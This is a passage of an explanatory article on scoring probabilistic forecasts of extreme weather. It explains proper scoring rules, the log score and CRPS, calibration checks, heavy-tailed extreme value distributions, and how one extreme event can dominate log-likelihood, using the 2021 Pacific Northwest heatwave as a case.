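# Scoring probabilistic forecasts of floods, heat and other extreme weather

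## What is a probabilistic forecast of extreme weather, and what does it mean to score one?

A probabilistic weather forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of possible outcomes, whereas a traditional forecast gives a single value. Weather and river services issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature, rain, wind and water level, and much of their value comes from predicting the extremes that do the most damage, such as heatwaves and floods. Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for checking forecasts against what happened. A single predicted value is easy to check by subtracting it from the outcome, but it is less obvious how to compare a probability with the outcome.

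A probabilistic forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature in a town might be a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. This forecast gives a 2.3% chance of passing 34 °C and about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching 36 °C. If the temperature does reach 36 °C, the forecast looks bad but isn't necessarily wrong. A service that issues good forecasts of this kind for a thousand towns should see an outcome that unusual about once a day.

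In *Ensemble Verification I*, a training course at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Leutbecher (2024) asks students whether a forecast that gave a 10% chance of rain was good if it then rained. The options are yes, no and "I don't know", and only "I don't know" is defensible. The forecast is a probability distribution, but the observation is a single value, which does not reveal what the right distribution was. A single day can refute a forecast only if the forecast probability was exactly 0% or 100%.

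Judging probabilistic forecasts therefore requires many cases. Among 100 independent days with a 10% forecast of rain, about ten should be wet, give or take three, and 25 wet days would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Judging forecasts of rare events takes much longer. If a service correctly gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 every day for a year, there is a 69% chance that the event won't occur that year. If the true probability is three times as high, the chance is still 33%. A year without the event is therefore very weak evidence about which probability was correct.

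### Ensembles and predictive distributions

A weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. That estimate is never exact, so forecasting centres run the model many times. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, which describes the system in use since May 2026, each member starts from slightly different initial data, and the variation among the results indicates how predictable the weather is. The guide also covers a machine-learning model that ECMWF runs alongside its physics-based one, and scoring works the same way for both.

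In a toy example, the five members of an ensemble forecast maximum temperatures of 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 °C. The mean is 30 °C. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation, called the ensemble's spread, is 2 °C.

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members that exceed a threshold. According to ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, if 34% of members exceed it, the probability of exceeding it is 34%. For 34 °C, the toy ensemble then gives 0%, but five runs are too few to justify that figure. According to the same guidance, an event that no member predicts may still have a nonzero probability, and forecasters might assign it 1–2%. Another approach is to fit a smooth distribution to the members. A normal distribution with their mean and spread is the opening forecast, which gives 2.3%.

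The full distribution, however it was produced, is called the predictive distribution. Its cumulative distribution function, F(z), is the probability that the outcome is at most z, so in the example F(34) = 0.977. The density f is the slope of F, and here it is 0.199 per °C at 30 °C and 0.0022 per °C at 36 °C. Because density is probability per degree, multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval gives approximately the probability that the outcome falls in that interval. The chance of a particular tenth of a degree near 30 °C is therefore about 2%.

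### Why a score should be proper

A scoring rule S takes a predictive distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number S(F, y). In weather forecasting, this number is usually a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many cases.

Not every plausible-looking rule is safe to use. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome Y follows a distribution G. She can work out the average penalty she should expect from issuing G, and also from issuing anything else. In the form given by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a rule is proper if

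$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Under a proper rule she can't improve her expected score by misreporting. Under a strictly proper one, any misreport makes it worse.

An event with two outcomes shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let x be 1 if a river floods and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the issued probability. Absolute error, |p − x|, seems a reasonable penalty. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, work out its consequences for a forecaster whose true belief is q. Her expected penalty is

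$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p \;=\; q+p(1-2q).$$

For any q below one half, the expected penalty rises with p, so the forecaster minimizes it by issuing p = 0. If she believes there is a 10% chance of a flood, her expected penalty is 0.18 if she issues 10% and 0.10 if she issues zero. The chance of a flood on a given day is almost always below one half, so a service that tried to minimize this penalty would almost always issue a probability of zero.

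Squaring the error repairs the incentive. The Brier score, (p − x)², has the expected value

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at p = q. The forecaster with a 10% belief now expects 0.09 if she is honest and 0.10 if she issues zero.

Proper scores also matter for computer models, because developers tune models by minimising a score, and an improper score leads them to the wrong model. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, even when the score has no influence on a forecaster's behaviour.

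Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed on real data the damage that improper scores can do. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure from a five-member ensemble over the Pacific Northwest. The ensemble was overconfident, with a typical error in its mean of 3.30 millibars against a typical spread of 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and found the r that gave the best result on each score. Under four proper scores, the best r ranged from 1.62 to 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under two improper scores, the density at the outcome and the probability within a millibar of it (higher is better for both), the best r was 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. Tuning the system on either improper score would have removed nearly all of the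 stated uncertainty from an ensemble that already had too little.

### The log score and the CRPS

Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The log score is minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y).$$

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes a forecast for being wide, and the second penalizes it in proportion to the square of its error, measured in standard deviations.

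The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The function **1**{y ≤ z} is a step that is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The forecast's curve rises from 0 to 1 more gradually, and the CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the gap is 1 between that value and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS is in the units of the variable, here degrees.

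At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most z. This lets us prove that the CRPS is proper. If the true distribution is G, the expected Brier score at z is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)), by the same algebra as for the flood. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero at every threshold when F = G. For the CRPS to be strictly proper, Gneiting and Raftery also require the distributions to have a finite mean.

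For a normal forecast the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

The table applies both formulas to the opening forecast and to a second forecast with the same mean and twice the spread. Each forecast is scored for two outcomes, an ordinary 31 °C and an unusual 36 °C.

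| Forecast | Log score at 31 °C | Log score at 36 °C | CRPS at 31 °C | CRPS at 36 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 30, spread 2 | 1.74 | 6.11 | 0.66 °C | 4.87 °C |
| Mean 30, spread 4 | 2.34 | 3.43 | 1.03 °C | 3.98 °C |

Under both scores, the narrow forecast does better on the ordinary day and the cautious one does better on the hot day, but the gaps differ in size. Imagine a long run of days on which the temperature is always either 31 or 36 °C. The cautious forecast has the better average log score once hot days make up more than about 18% of the run, but it has the better average CRPS only above about 29%. Between those figures the two scores rank the forecasts differently, even though both are proper. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, state the general rule that every proper score is best, on average,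 for the true distribution, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on the score. Real forecasts are all imperfect, so the choice of score matters, especially when rare outcomes carry large penalties.

The CRPS also applies directly to an ensemble, with no fitted curve, through the identity

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself. For the five temperatures above and an outcome of 31 °C, this comes to 1.80 − 1.12 = 0.68 °C. At 36 °C it is 6.00 − 1.12 = 4.88 °C. The fitted normal curve gave nearly the same values.

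### Calibration and sharpness

A single average score ranks forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with the worse one, so forecasters also look at calibration and sharpness separately. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. Over many cases, the outcomes should look like random draws from the predictive distributions. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

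Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone. A forecast of exactly 30 °C every day is perfectly sharp but useless. A climatological forecast is always the long-run distribution of temperatures for the season. In a stable climate it is calibrated by construction, but Leutbecher points out that this reliability does not amount to skill. The forecast is the same the day before a heatwave as on any other day of the season.

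The standard check of calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the value F(y) of the forecast's cumulative distribution function F at the outcome y. For the opening forecast, the PIT is 0.69 if the temperature reaches 31 °C and 0.9987 if it reaches 36 °C. If outcomes follow the forecasts, a tenth of them should fall below the forecast's 10% point, half below its median, and so on, so the PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram should be flat.

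The counterpart for an ensemble is the rank histogram. The members are sorted by value each day, and the histogram counts how often the observation falls into each slot between or beyond them. Five members create six slots, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest, and in a calibrated ensemble each slot collects a sixth of the observations. The observation should therefore fall outside the range of a five-member ensemble on one day in three, which surprises people who read that range as a limit. A U-shaped histogram, with too many observations in the end slots, often means that the ensembles are too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

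The rank histogram gives little detail about extremes. With 50 members, its top slot holds everything above the largest member, roughly the upper 2% of outcomes. The histogram shows how often the observation landed there, but not whether it exceeded the largest member by one degree or by ten.

A flat histogram can also mislead. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that an unreliable ensemble can produce one, and Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around the problem. For each of 10,000 cases they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, to stand for the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

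- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster blends the correct distribution half and half with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random.
- The fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one too wide.

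All four had essentially flat PIT histograms. The widths of their prediction intervals and their average scores told them apart.

| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

In this case both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last, because a proper score measures both calibration and sharpness. The simulation is deliberately artificial, but forecasts whose errors cancel across the sample are fairly common. Wessel and colleagues note that a version of this problem affects extremes, since a forecast can pass the usual PIT check over all days and still be unreliable on the dangerous ones.

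### Heavy tails and return periods

The opening forecast was a normal distribution, whose tail thins out very fast. Many damaging quantities don't have tails like that. Extremes are also rare in any record, so statisticians rely on theory for the shape of the tail.

The theory starts from one of two ways of picking out extremes, and Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, give the distribution that goes with each. The first takes the maximum of each block of time, such as the highest river flow of each year. When the blocks are long, the generalized extreme value distribution is the natural model for such maxima, much as the normal distribution is for averages:

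$$F(y)=\exp\left\{-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The second takes every value above a high threshold u. Here the model is the generalized Pareto distribution, under which the chance of exceeding y, given that the value has passed u, is

$$P(Y>y\mid Y>u)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

In these formulas, μ is a location and σ and σ_u are scales. The shape parameter ξ determines how the tail behaves. When ξ is zero, the Pareto formula becomes an exponential, exp(−(y − u)/σ_u). When ξ is negative, the bracket reaches zero at u + σ_u/|ξ|, and larger values are impossible. When ξ is positive, the distribution is called heavy-tailed. It has no upper limit, and the probability of exceeding y falls off like y to the power −1/ξ.

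The chance of very heavy rain depends strongly on ξ. Suppose the threshold is 50 mm of rain in a day and the scale is 10 mm. The table gives the chance that a day with more than 50 mm also exceeds a higher amount.

| Shape ξ | Passes 60 mm | Passes 100 mm | Passes 150 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 3.1% | 0.41% |

Just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, the three tails are hard to tell apart. At 150 mm, the heavy tail gives about 90 times the probability that the exponential one does, and the bounded tail gives zero. A modest error in the shape, which data from ordinary days would barely reveal, can therefore determine whether a forecast treats a catastrophic flood as possible. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir faced this problem when they modelled daily peak winds at Valkenburg in the Netherlands, using 3,104 days of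 observations. They let the location and scale vary with the day's weather but held the shape constant, because estimates of it are so sensitive to the particular sample.

Rainfall and river flow are the usual examples of heavy tails. Analysts often fit temperature extremes with a negative ξ, which implies a highest possible temperature. That limit is an estimate, and the forecast gives zero probability to any temperature above it. Only an outcome with zero probability can refute the forecast in a single day, so one temperature above the limit is enough to do so.

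Engineers and the public mostly meet these distributions through the return period. The T-year level is the value that the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting F(y) = 1 − 1/T in the extreme value formula and solving for y gives

$$y_T=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\bigl(-\ln(1-1/T)\bigr)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

For a river with μ = 1,000 and σ = 300 cubic metres per second and a shape of 0.2, the 10-year flow is about 1,850 and the 100-year flow about 3,260. With a shape of zero, the figures would be 1,675 and 2,380. The higher shape therefore raises the 10-year flow by about a tenth and the 100-year flow by more than a third, which is a large difference when setting the height of a flood wall.

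A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the years are independent and the climate is steady, the chance of at least one in any 30 years is 26%. On an average day the chance is roughly 1 in 36,500. A forecast of 5% for tomorrow is about 1,800 times higher, but even if that 5% is exactly right, no such flood will follow 19 out of 20 such forecasts on average.

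## What does log-likelihood measure, and why do forecasters use it?

The likelihood of a set of forecasts is the probability, or probability density, that they assigned to all the observed outcomes together. If the days are independent, the likelihood is the product of the daily values, so its logarithm is the sum of the daily logarithms. Dividing that sum by the number of days and reversing the sign gives the average log score.

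Take a river with a 10% chance of flooding on each of 100 independent days, and suppose it floods on ten of them. One service forecast 10% every day and another forecast 2%. The ratio of their likelihoods is

$$\left(\frac{0.10}{0.02}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{90}\approx 4{,}600.$$

Statisticians have long fitted models by choosing the parameters with the highest likelihood. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that this is the same as minimising the average log score.

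### Distance from the truth, in nats and bits

Suppose outcomes follow a density g and a forecaster issues f. The expected log score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}[-\log f(Y)]=-\int g\log g\,dy+\int g\log\frac{g}{f}\,dy.$$

The first integral, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the weather, which no forecaster can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. Because log x is never more than x − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when f = g. The log score is therefore strictly proper, and the divergence is exactly how much a wrong forecast worsens the expected score.

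For the river, the integrals become sums. The entropy is 0.325 and the 2% forecast has an expected log score of 0.409, so the divergence is 0.084 per day. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.122 bits. Over 100 days the difference adds up to 8.4 nats, and raising e to that power gives the same ratio of 4,600 as before.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, values the log score partly because its units are interpretable. A lead of one bit means that a forecast gave the outcomes, on average, twice the probability that its rival did. The lead can also be expressed as a betting return. Suppose a gambler spreads all her money over the possible outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities, at odds that would be fair if her rival's were correct. Each day her money is multiplied by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided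 by the probability her rival gave it. If she gave an event a 10% chance each day, her rival gave it 2%, and it happened on 10 of 100 days, she would finish with about 4,600 times her stake.

The divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, which matters when events are rare. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, Jewson imagines an event with a true probability of 4% and two forecasts of it, 10% and 0%. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by 0.0036 for the 10% forecast and by only 0.0016 for the 0% forecast, so it favors the 0% forecast. The expected log score exceeds its minimum by 0.025 nats for the 10% forecast and by an infinite amount for the 0% forecast, since the event will eventually happen. Jewson thinks the 10% forecast is clearly better, but that depends on the user. It is better for someone who should take precautions at a 2% risk, while the 0% forecast is better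 for someone who should act only at 7%.

The divergence is also asymmetric. Suppose the true temperature distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and two normal forecasts have the right mean but standard deviations of 4 °C and 1 °C. The divergence is 0.32 nats for the wide forecast and 0.81 for the narrow one. The CRPS ranks them in the opposite order, with the wide forecast scoring on average 0.18 °C worse than the true distribution would and the narrow one 0.09 °C worse. Du compares normal forecasts like these and warns against concluding that either score always favours wide or narrow ones.

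### Only the density at the outcome counts

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast assigned to the value that occurred.

With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score, apart from trivial rescalings, that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose outcome i has true probability qᵢ and forecast probability pᵢ, and a local rule gives a penalty s(pᵢ) when it occurs. The forecaster minimises the sum of qᵢ s(pᵢ), with the probabilities adding up to 1. For the true probabilities to be the best forecast, qᵢ s′(qᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, one probability can change while another stays fixed, so x s′(x) must be constant, and s must be a multiple of −log x plus a constant. With only two outcomes the condition is weaker, and the Brier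 score also meets it. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes the same exception. *Proper local scoring rules* (2012) describes further rules that become available if a score may also use the derivatives of the density at the outcome.

Du argues that locality is a virtue, because a non-local score can reward a forecast for probability it placed on values that did not occur. Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive by the afternoon. Forecast A spreads half its probability evenly over 27–29 °C and half over 33–35 °C. Forecast B is the same but three degrees higher, at 30–32 °C and 36–38 °C. The temperature reaches 31 °C. Forecast B gave a 50% chance to the band around that value, and forecast A ruled it out. Yet A gets the better CRPS, 1.33 °C against 1.58 °C for B, because 31 °C is A's median. The log score favours B, at 1.39 against infinity for A.

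The example counts against the CRPS less than it seems to, because the CRPS is proper. If temperatures really followed B, B would score better on average. Locality also has a drawback, since a forecast that put all its probability half a degree from the outcome gets the same infinite penalty as one that put it all twenty degrees away.

### The most powerful test

A stronger argument for the log score comes from hypothesis testing. Suppose that one of two fully specified distributions, f₀ and f₁, produced the data, and an analyst has to decide which. She accepts a 5% chance of rejecting f₀ when it is true, and wants to maximize the test's power, which is the chance of rejecting f₀ when f₁ is true.

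Any test amounts to a list of the data sets that would lead her to reject f₀. Putting a data set on the list uses up part of the 5%, namely its probability under f₀, and adds its probability under f₁ to the power. The best list therefore starts with the data sets that have the highest ratio of f₁ to f₀ and continues until the 5% is spent. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In logarithms, she rejects f₀ when

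$$\sum_t \log f_1(y_t)-\sum_t\log f_0(y_t)>\log k,$$

where k sets the 5%. The left side is the total log score of f₀ minus that of f₁. No test based on any other score can have more power, which is the sense in which the log score uses the data efficiently.

She can then estimate how long she will have to wait from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount the log of the likelihood ratio grows per day. If the true chance of a flood is 10% and the rival forecast is 2%, the ratio reaches 100 to 1 after about 55 days. If the true chance is 3 in 1,000 and the rival forecast is 1 in 1,000, the divergence is only 0.0013 nats a day, and reaching the same ratio takes nearly ten years.

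Lerch and colleagues used the lemma to explain why, in some of their simulations, the plain log score performed about as well as scores designed for the tails. They also point out that forecasters don't know the right k in practice, so the usual Diebold–Mariano test instead divides the average score difference by an estimate of its standard error, and its false-alarm rate can differ from 5%. More seriously, the lemma assumes that one of the two forecasts is true. Small departures from that assumption reduce power only slightly, but the lemma's guarantee no longer holds when both forecasts are far from the truth.

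### A small river and a large one

Forecasters usually average scores over many places and days, some much less predictable than others. Suppose that river flow is normally distributed around its forecast mean, with a standard deviation of 5 cubic metres per second in a small river and 500 in a large one. Model A's only error is that its standard deviation for the large river is 10% too high. Model B is wrong only for the small river, where its standard deviation is twice the true value. The table shows how far each expected score is above its minimum.

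| Model | CRPS, small river | CRPS, large river | CRPS, average | Log score, small river | Log score, large river | Log score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.16 |

Models A and B each have one fault, which is slight in A and severe in B. Model B still has the better average CRPS, but model A has a far better log score.

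Bolin and Wallin (2019) named this difference in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. A score is locally scale invariant if a small error in the mean or spread of a perfect forecast, proportional to the true standard deviation σ, worsens the expected score by an amount that doesn't depend on σ. For a normal forecast whose mean is off by aσ, the expected log score worsens by a²/2 on any river. The expected CRPS worsens by about 0.28σa², so the same relative error counts 100 times as much on the large river. The same weighting applies to days, so a calm, predictable week has little effect on a year's average CRPS.

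The effect can be large in real data. Bolin and Wallin modelled the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm, and found that dropping the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS. Dividing by the score of a reference forecast, a common remedy, generally makes a proper score improper. They proposed the scaled CRPS instead, which, written so that lower is better, is

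$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

As in the CRPS, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is strictly proper and locally scale invariant, and it ranks model A first in the river example. Unlike the log score, it doesn't need a density, so it can be computed directly from ensemble members, but it is undefined if all the members are identical.

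Equal weighting suits some purposes better than others. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that it suits extreme rainfall because drains and roads in each place have adapted to the local scale of events, so accuracy matters equally everywhere. Bolin and Wallin give a counterexample from disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. An agency concerned with total flood damage might likewise want large rivers to count for more, but the CRPS weights rivers by their uncertainty in cubic metres per second, which is a poor measure of damage.

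### Flow or log flow

Hydrologists often model the logarithm of flow, because flows are skewed. If log flow has density h, then flow q has density h(log q)/q. The factor 1/q is called the Jacobian, and it allows for the way the logarithm squeezes high flows together. The log score for flow is therefore

$$-\log h(\log q)+\log q.$$

The extra term, log q, depends only on the observation, so it is the same for every forecast and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Du proves the same result for any smooth one-to-one transformation.

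The CRPS lacks this protection. Suppose two forecasts of log flow are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. One has a median flow of 50 cubic metres per second and the other 170, and the river reaches 100.

| Median forecast | CRPS, flow | CRPS, log flow | Log score, flow | Log score, log flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.4 | 0.45 | 5.79 | 1.19 |
| 170 | 45.4 | 0.32 | 5.39 | 0.79 |

The lower forecast has the better CRPS for flow and the worse CRPS for log flow, because 50 is closer to 100 in cubic metres but further from it as a ratio. The log score favours the higher forecast by 0.40 nats on both scales. Du found a similar reversal between wind speed and wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed, and regards it as a reason to doubt the CRPS. A user who knows which scale matters could reasonably disagree and compute the CRPS on that scale.

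The log score's advantage disappears if someone forgets the Jacobian. If one team scores the lower forecast on log flow and gets 1.19, while another scores the higher forecast on flow and gets 5.39, the lower forecast appears to have given the observed flow 67 times the density that the higher one did. The true ratio is about two thirds. The error is log q, where q is the observed flow, so it is largest on flood days and changes with the units. Measuring flow in litres per second would add 6.9 nats. The error cancels if both teams leave out the same term, but not when a model tunes its own transformation. Such a model can lower its score without limit by shrinking the scale of the data, even if its forecasts don't improve.

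### Does the ensemble spread improve the likelihood?

Weather forecasters have mostly preferred the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), but Jewson argued in a series of papers that they should adopt the likelihood. In *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*, he observes that forecasters can then use the same measure to fit a forecast and to judge it. The likelihood also extends mean squared error, since both give the same ranking for normal forecasts with the same constant spread. It can also account for errors that are correlated from day to day, whereas a simple average of daily scores ignores that correlation.

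Jewson applied log-likelihood mainly to the ensemble spread. Forecasters hope that a wide ensemble signals an uncertain day. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* tests whether that signal improves the final forecast, using a year of ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of daily mean temperature at London Heathrow in 2002. Jewson turned each ensemble into a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the ensemble mean m, and tried four formulas for its standard deviation, where s is the ensemble spread and γ and δ are fitted constants.

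| Standard deviation | Result, judged by likelihood |
|---|---|
| γ | Better than climatology at all lead times in the fitted data |
| s | Worse than climatology one and two days ahead |
| δs | Worse than a constant at most lead times |
| γ + δs | Best in the fitted data, by a tiny margin |

The raw spread did badly because the ensemble was much too narrow at short range. Multiplying it by a constant corrected its average width but exaggerated its day-to-day variation. The last formula sets the average width and the variation separately, and its δ was clearly different from zero, so the spread carried some information. Yet when Jewson fitted the formulas on one half of the year and tested them on the other, the last formula did no better than a constant spread.

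This is because the calibrated standard deviation hardly varied. Jewson estimates that it varied by 5% to 20% of its average. If the true standard deviation varies by 10%, a forecaster who knows it exactly gains only about 0.01 nats a day over one who uses a constant. Over half a year the gain adds up to 1.8 nats, which is about as much as the total varies by chance. In *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, Jewson therefore recommends judging the spread by how much the log-likelihood changes when the calibrated forecast includes it, rather than by its correlation with the error.

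The test remains more useful than the result, which comes from one airport, one year and an ensemble system more than two decades old. In the fitting, Jewson also wrongly treated errors on successive days as independent. He calculated the likelihood over the whole range of temperatures, where ordinary days dominate, and accepts that restricting it to the tails might have shown more benefit from the spread. He also thought the spread might prove more useful for rain.

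## Where does log-likelihood mislead when outcomes are heavy-tailed?

In Jewson's year of Heathrow temperatures, ordinary days dominated the log-likelihood. A single extreme day can also dominate it, because the log score has no upper limit. The penalty for an extreme outcome is larger when the forecast's density falls off faster in the tail, and a normal density falls off very fast.

### One day can decide a year

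Consider two forecasts centred on zero. One is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The other is a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, which has a similar bell shape but heavy tails, with a shape parameter ξ of 1/5. For an outcome z, their log scores are

$$0.92+\frac{z^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97+3\ln\!\left(1+\frac{z^2}{5}\right).$$

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, Student t |
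|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 32.9 | 8.8 |

Suppose outcomes follow the normal forecast on 364 days of a year. Over those days, the Student t forecast scores worse by an average of 0.033 nats a day, or about 12.1 nats in total. The remaining day brings an extreme outcome. If that outcome is 6, the normal forecast scores 11.6 nats worse than the Student t forecast that day but still finishes the year half a nat ahead. If it is 7, the normal forecast scores 17.3 nats worse and finishes about 5 nats behind. The break-even point is 6.1, so the year's ranking depends on the exact size of one event.

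There is a good case that this is fair. The normal forecast gave an outcome of 6 or more a chance of about 1 in a billion, or once in 2.8 million years of daily forecasts. The Student t forecast gave it about 1 in 1,080, or once every three years. The observed value was 113,000 times as likely under the Student t forecast as under the normal, and anyone who had relied on the normal forecast would have been unprepared.

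One argument against log-likelihood is that a broken gauge or a typing error has the same effect on the score as a real flood. Many forecasters also choose a normal distribution for convenience, so an outcome six standard deviations out penalizes them for a tail probability they never considered. I would still count that as a fault in the forecast if users read probabilities from its tail, but the penalty is little evidence of how good the forecasts were on the other 364 days of the year.

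One day can decide which forecast has the better average score, but the Diebold–Mariano test gives some protection because that day alone can't make the difference statistically significant. Suppose two forecasts score the same on every day but one, and differ by D on that day. Over n days the mean difference is D/n, and its estimated standard error is also about D/n. The ratio is therefore about 1 however large D is, and significance at the 5% level requires about 2.

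### Outcomes that the forecast ruled out

A forecast that gives zero density to what happens gets an infinite log score. The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America exposed this problem in distributions with an upper bound.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the years up to 2020, with a location parameter that rose with global temperature. The distribution fitted those years very well, but its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put its upper bound at about 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The 2021 value exceeded that 35.5 °C estimate by more than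 4 °C.

Anyone who had issued this distribution for the summer of 2021 would have an infinite average log score, whatever they forecast afterwards. The penalty also rises abruptly near the bound. A similar distribution with a location of 31.5 °C, a scale of 1.6 °C and a shape of −0.4 has an upper bound of exactly 35.5 °C. Its log score is 6.0 for an outcome of 35.4 °C and infinite for outcomes of 35.6 °C and 39.7 °C, while its CRPS for the three outcomes is 2.6, 2.8 and 6.9 °C. Since the bound was itself uncertain by more than a degree, an infinite difference in score between 35.4 and 35.6 °C is hard to defend.

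Philip and colleagues tried two other fits, both using the knowledge that the event happened. In the first, they fitted only the years up to 2020 but rejected any distribution whose upper bound lay below 39.7 °C. The shape parameter rose to about −0.2, the fit to the earlier years became noticeably worse, and the event still had a return period of at least 10,000 years. In the second, they included 2021 in the data, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100 years. They used the 1,000-year estimate but found none of the three fits fully satisfying.

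Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, asked whether a better statistical model could have shown in advance that the 2021 heat was possible. They fitted four models to summer maxima from 438 weather stations for 1950–2020 and counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated upper bound.

| Model | Stations above the bound |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | 38.1% |
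| Each station alone, with drought, El Niño and urban growth added | 28.1% |
| Neighbouring stations share similar climates | 10.3% |
| Stations also share individual heatwaves | 3.4% |

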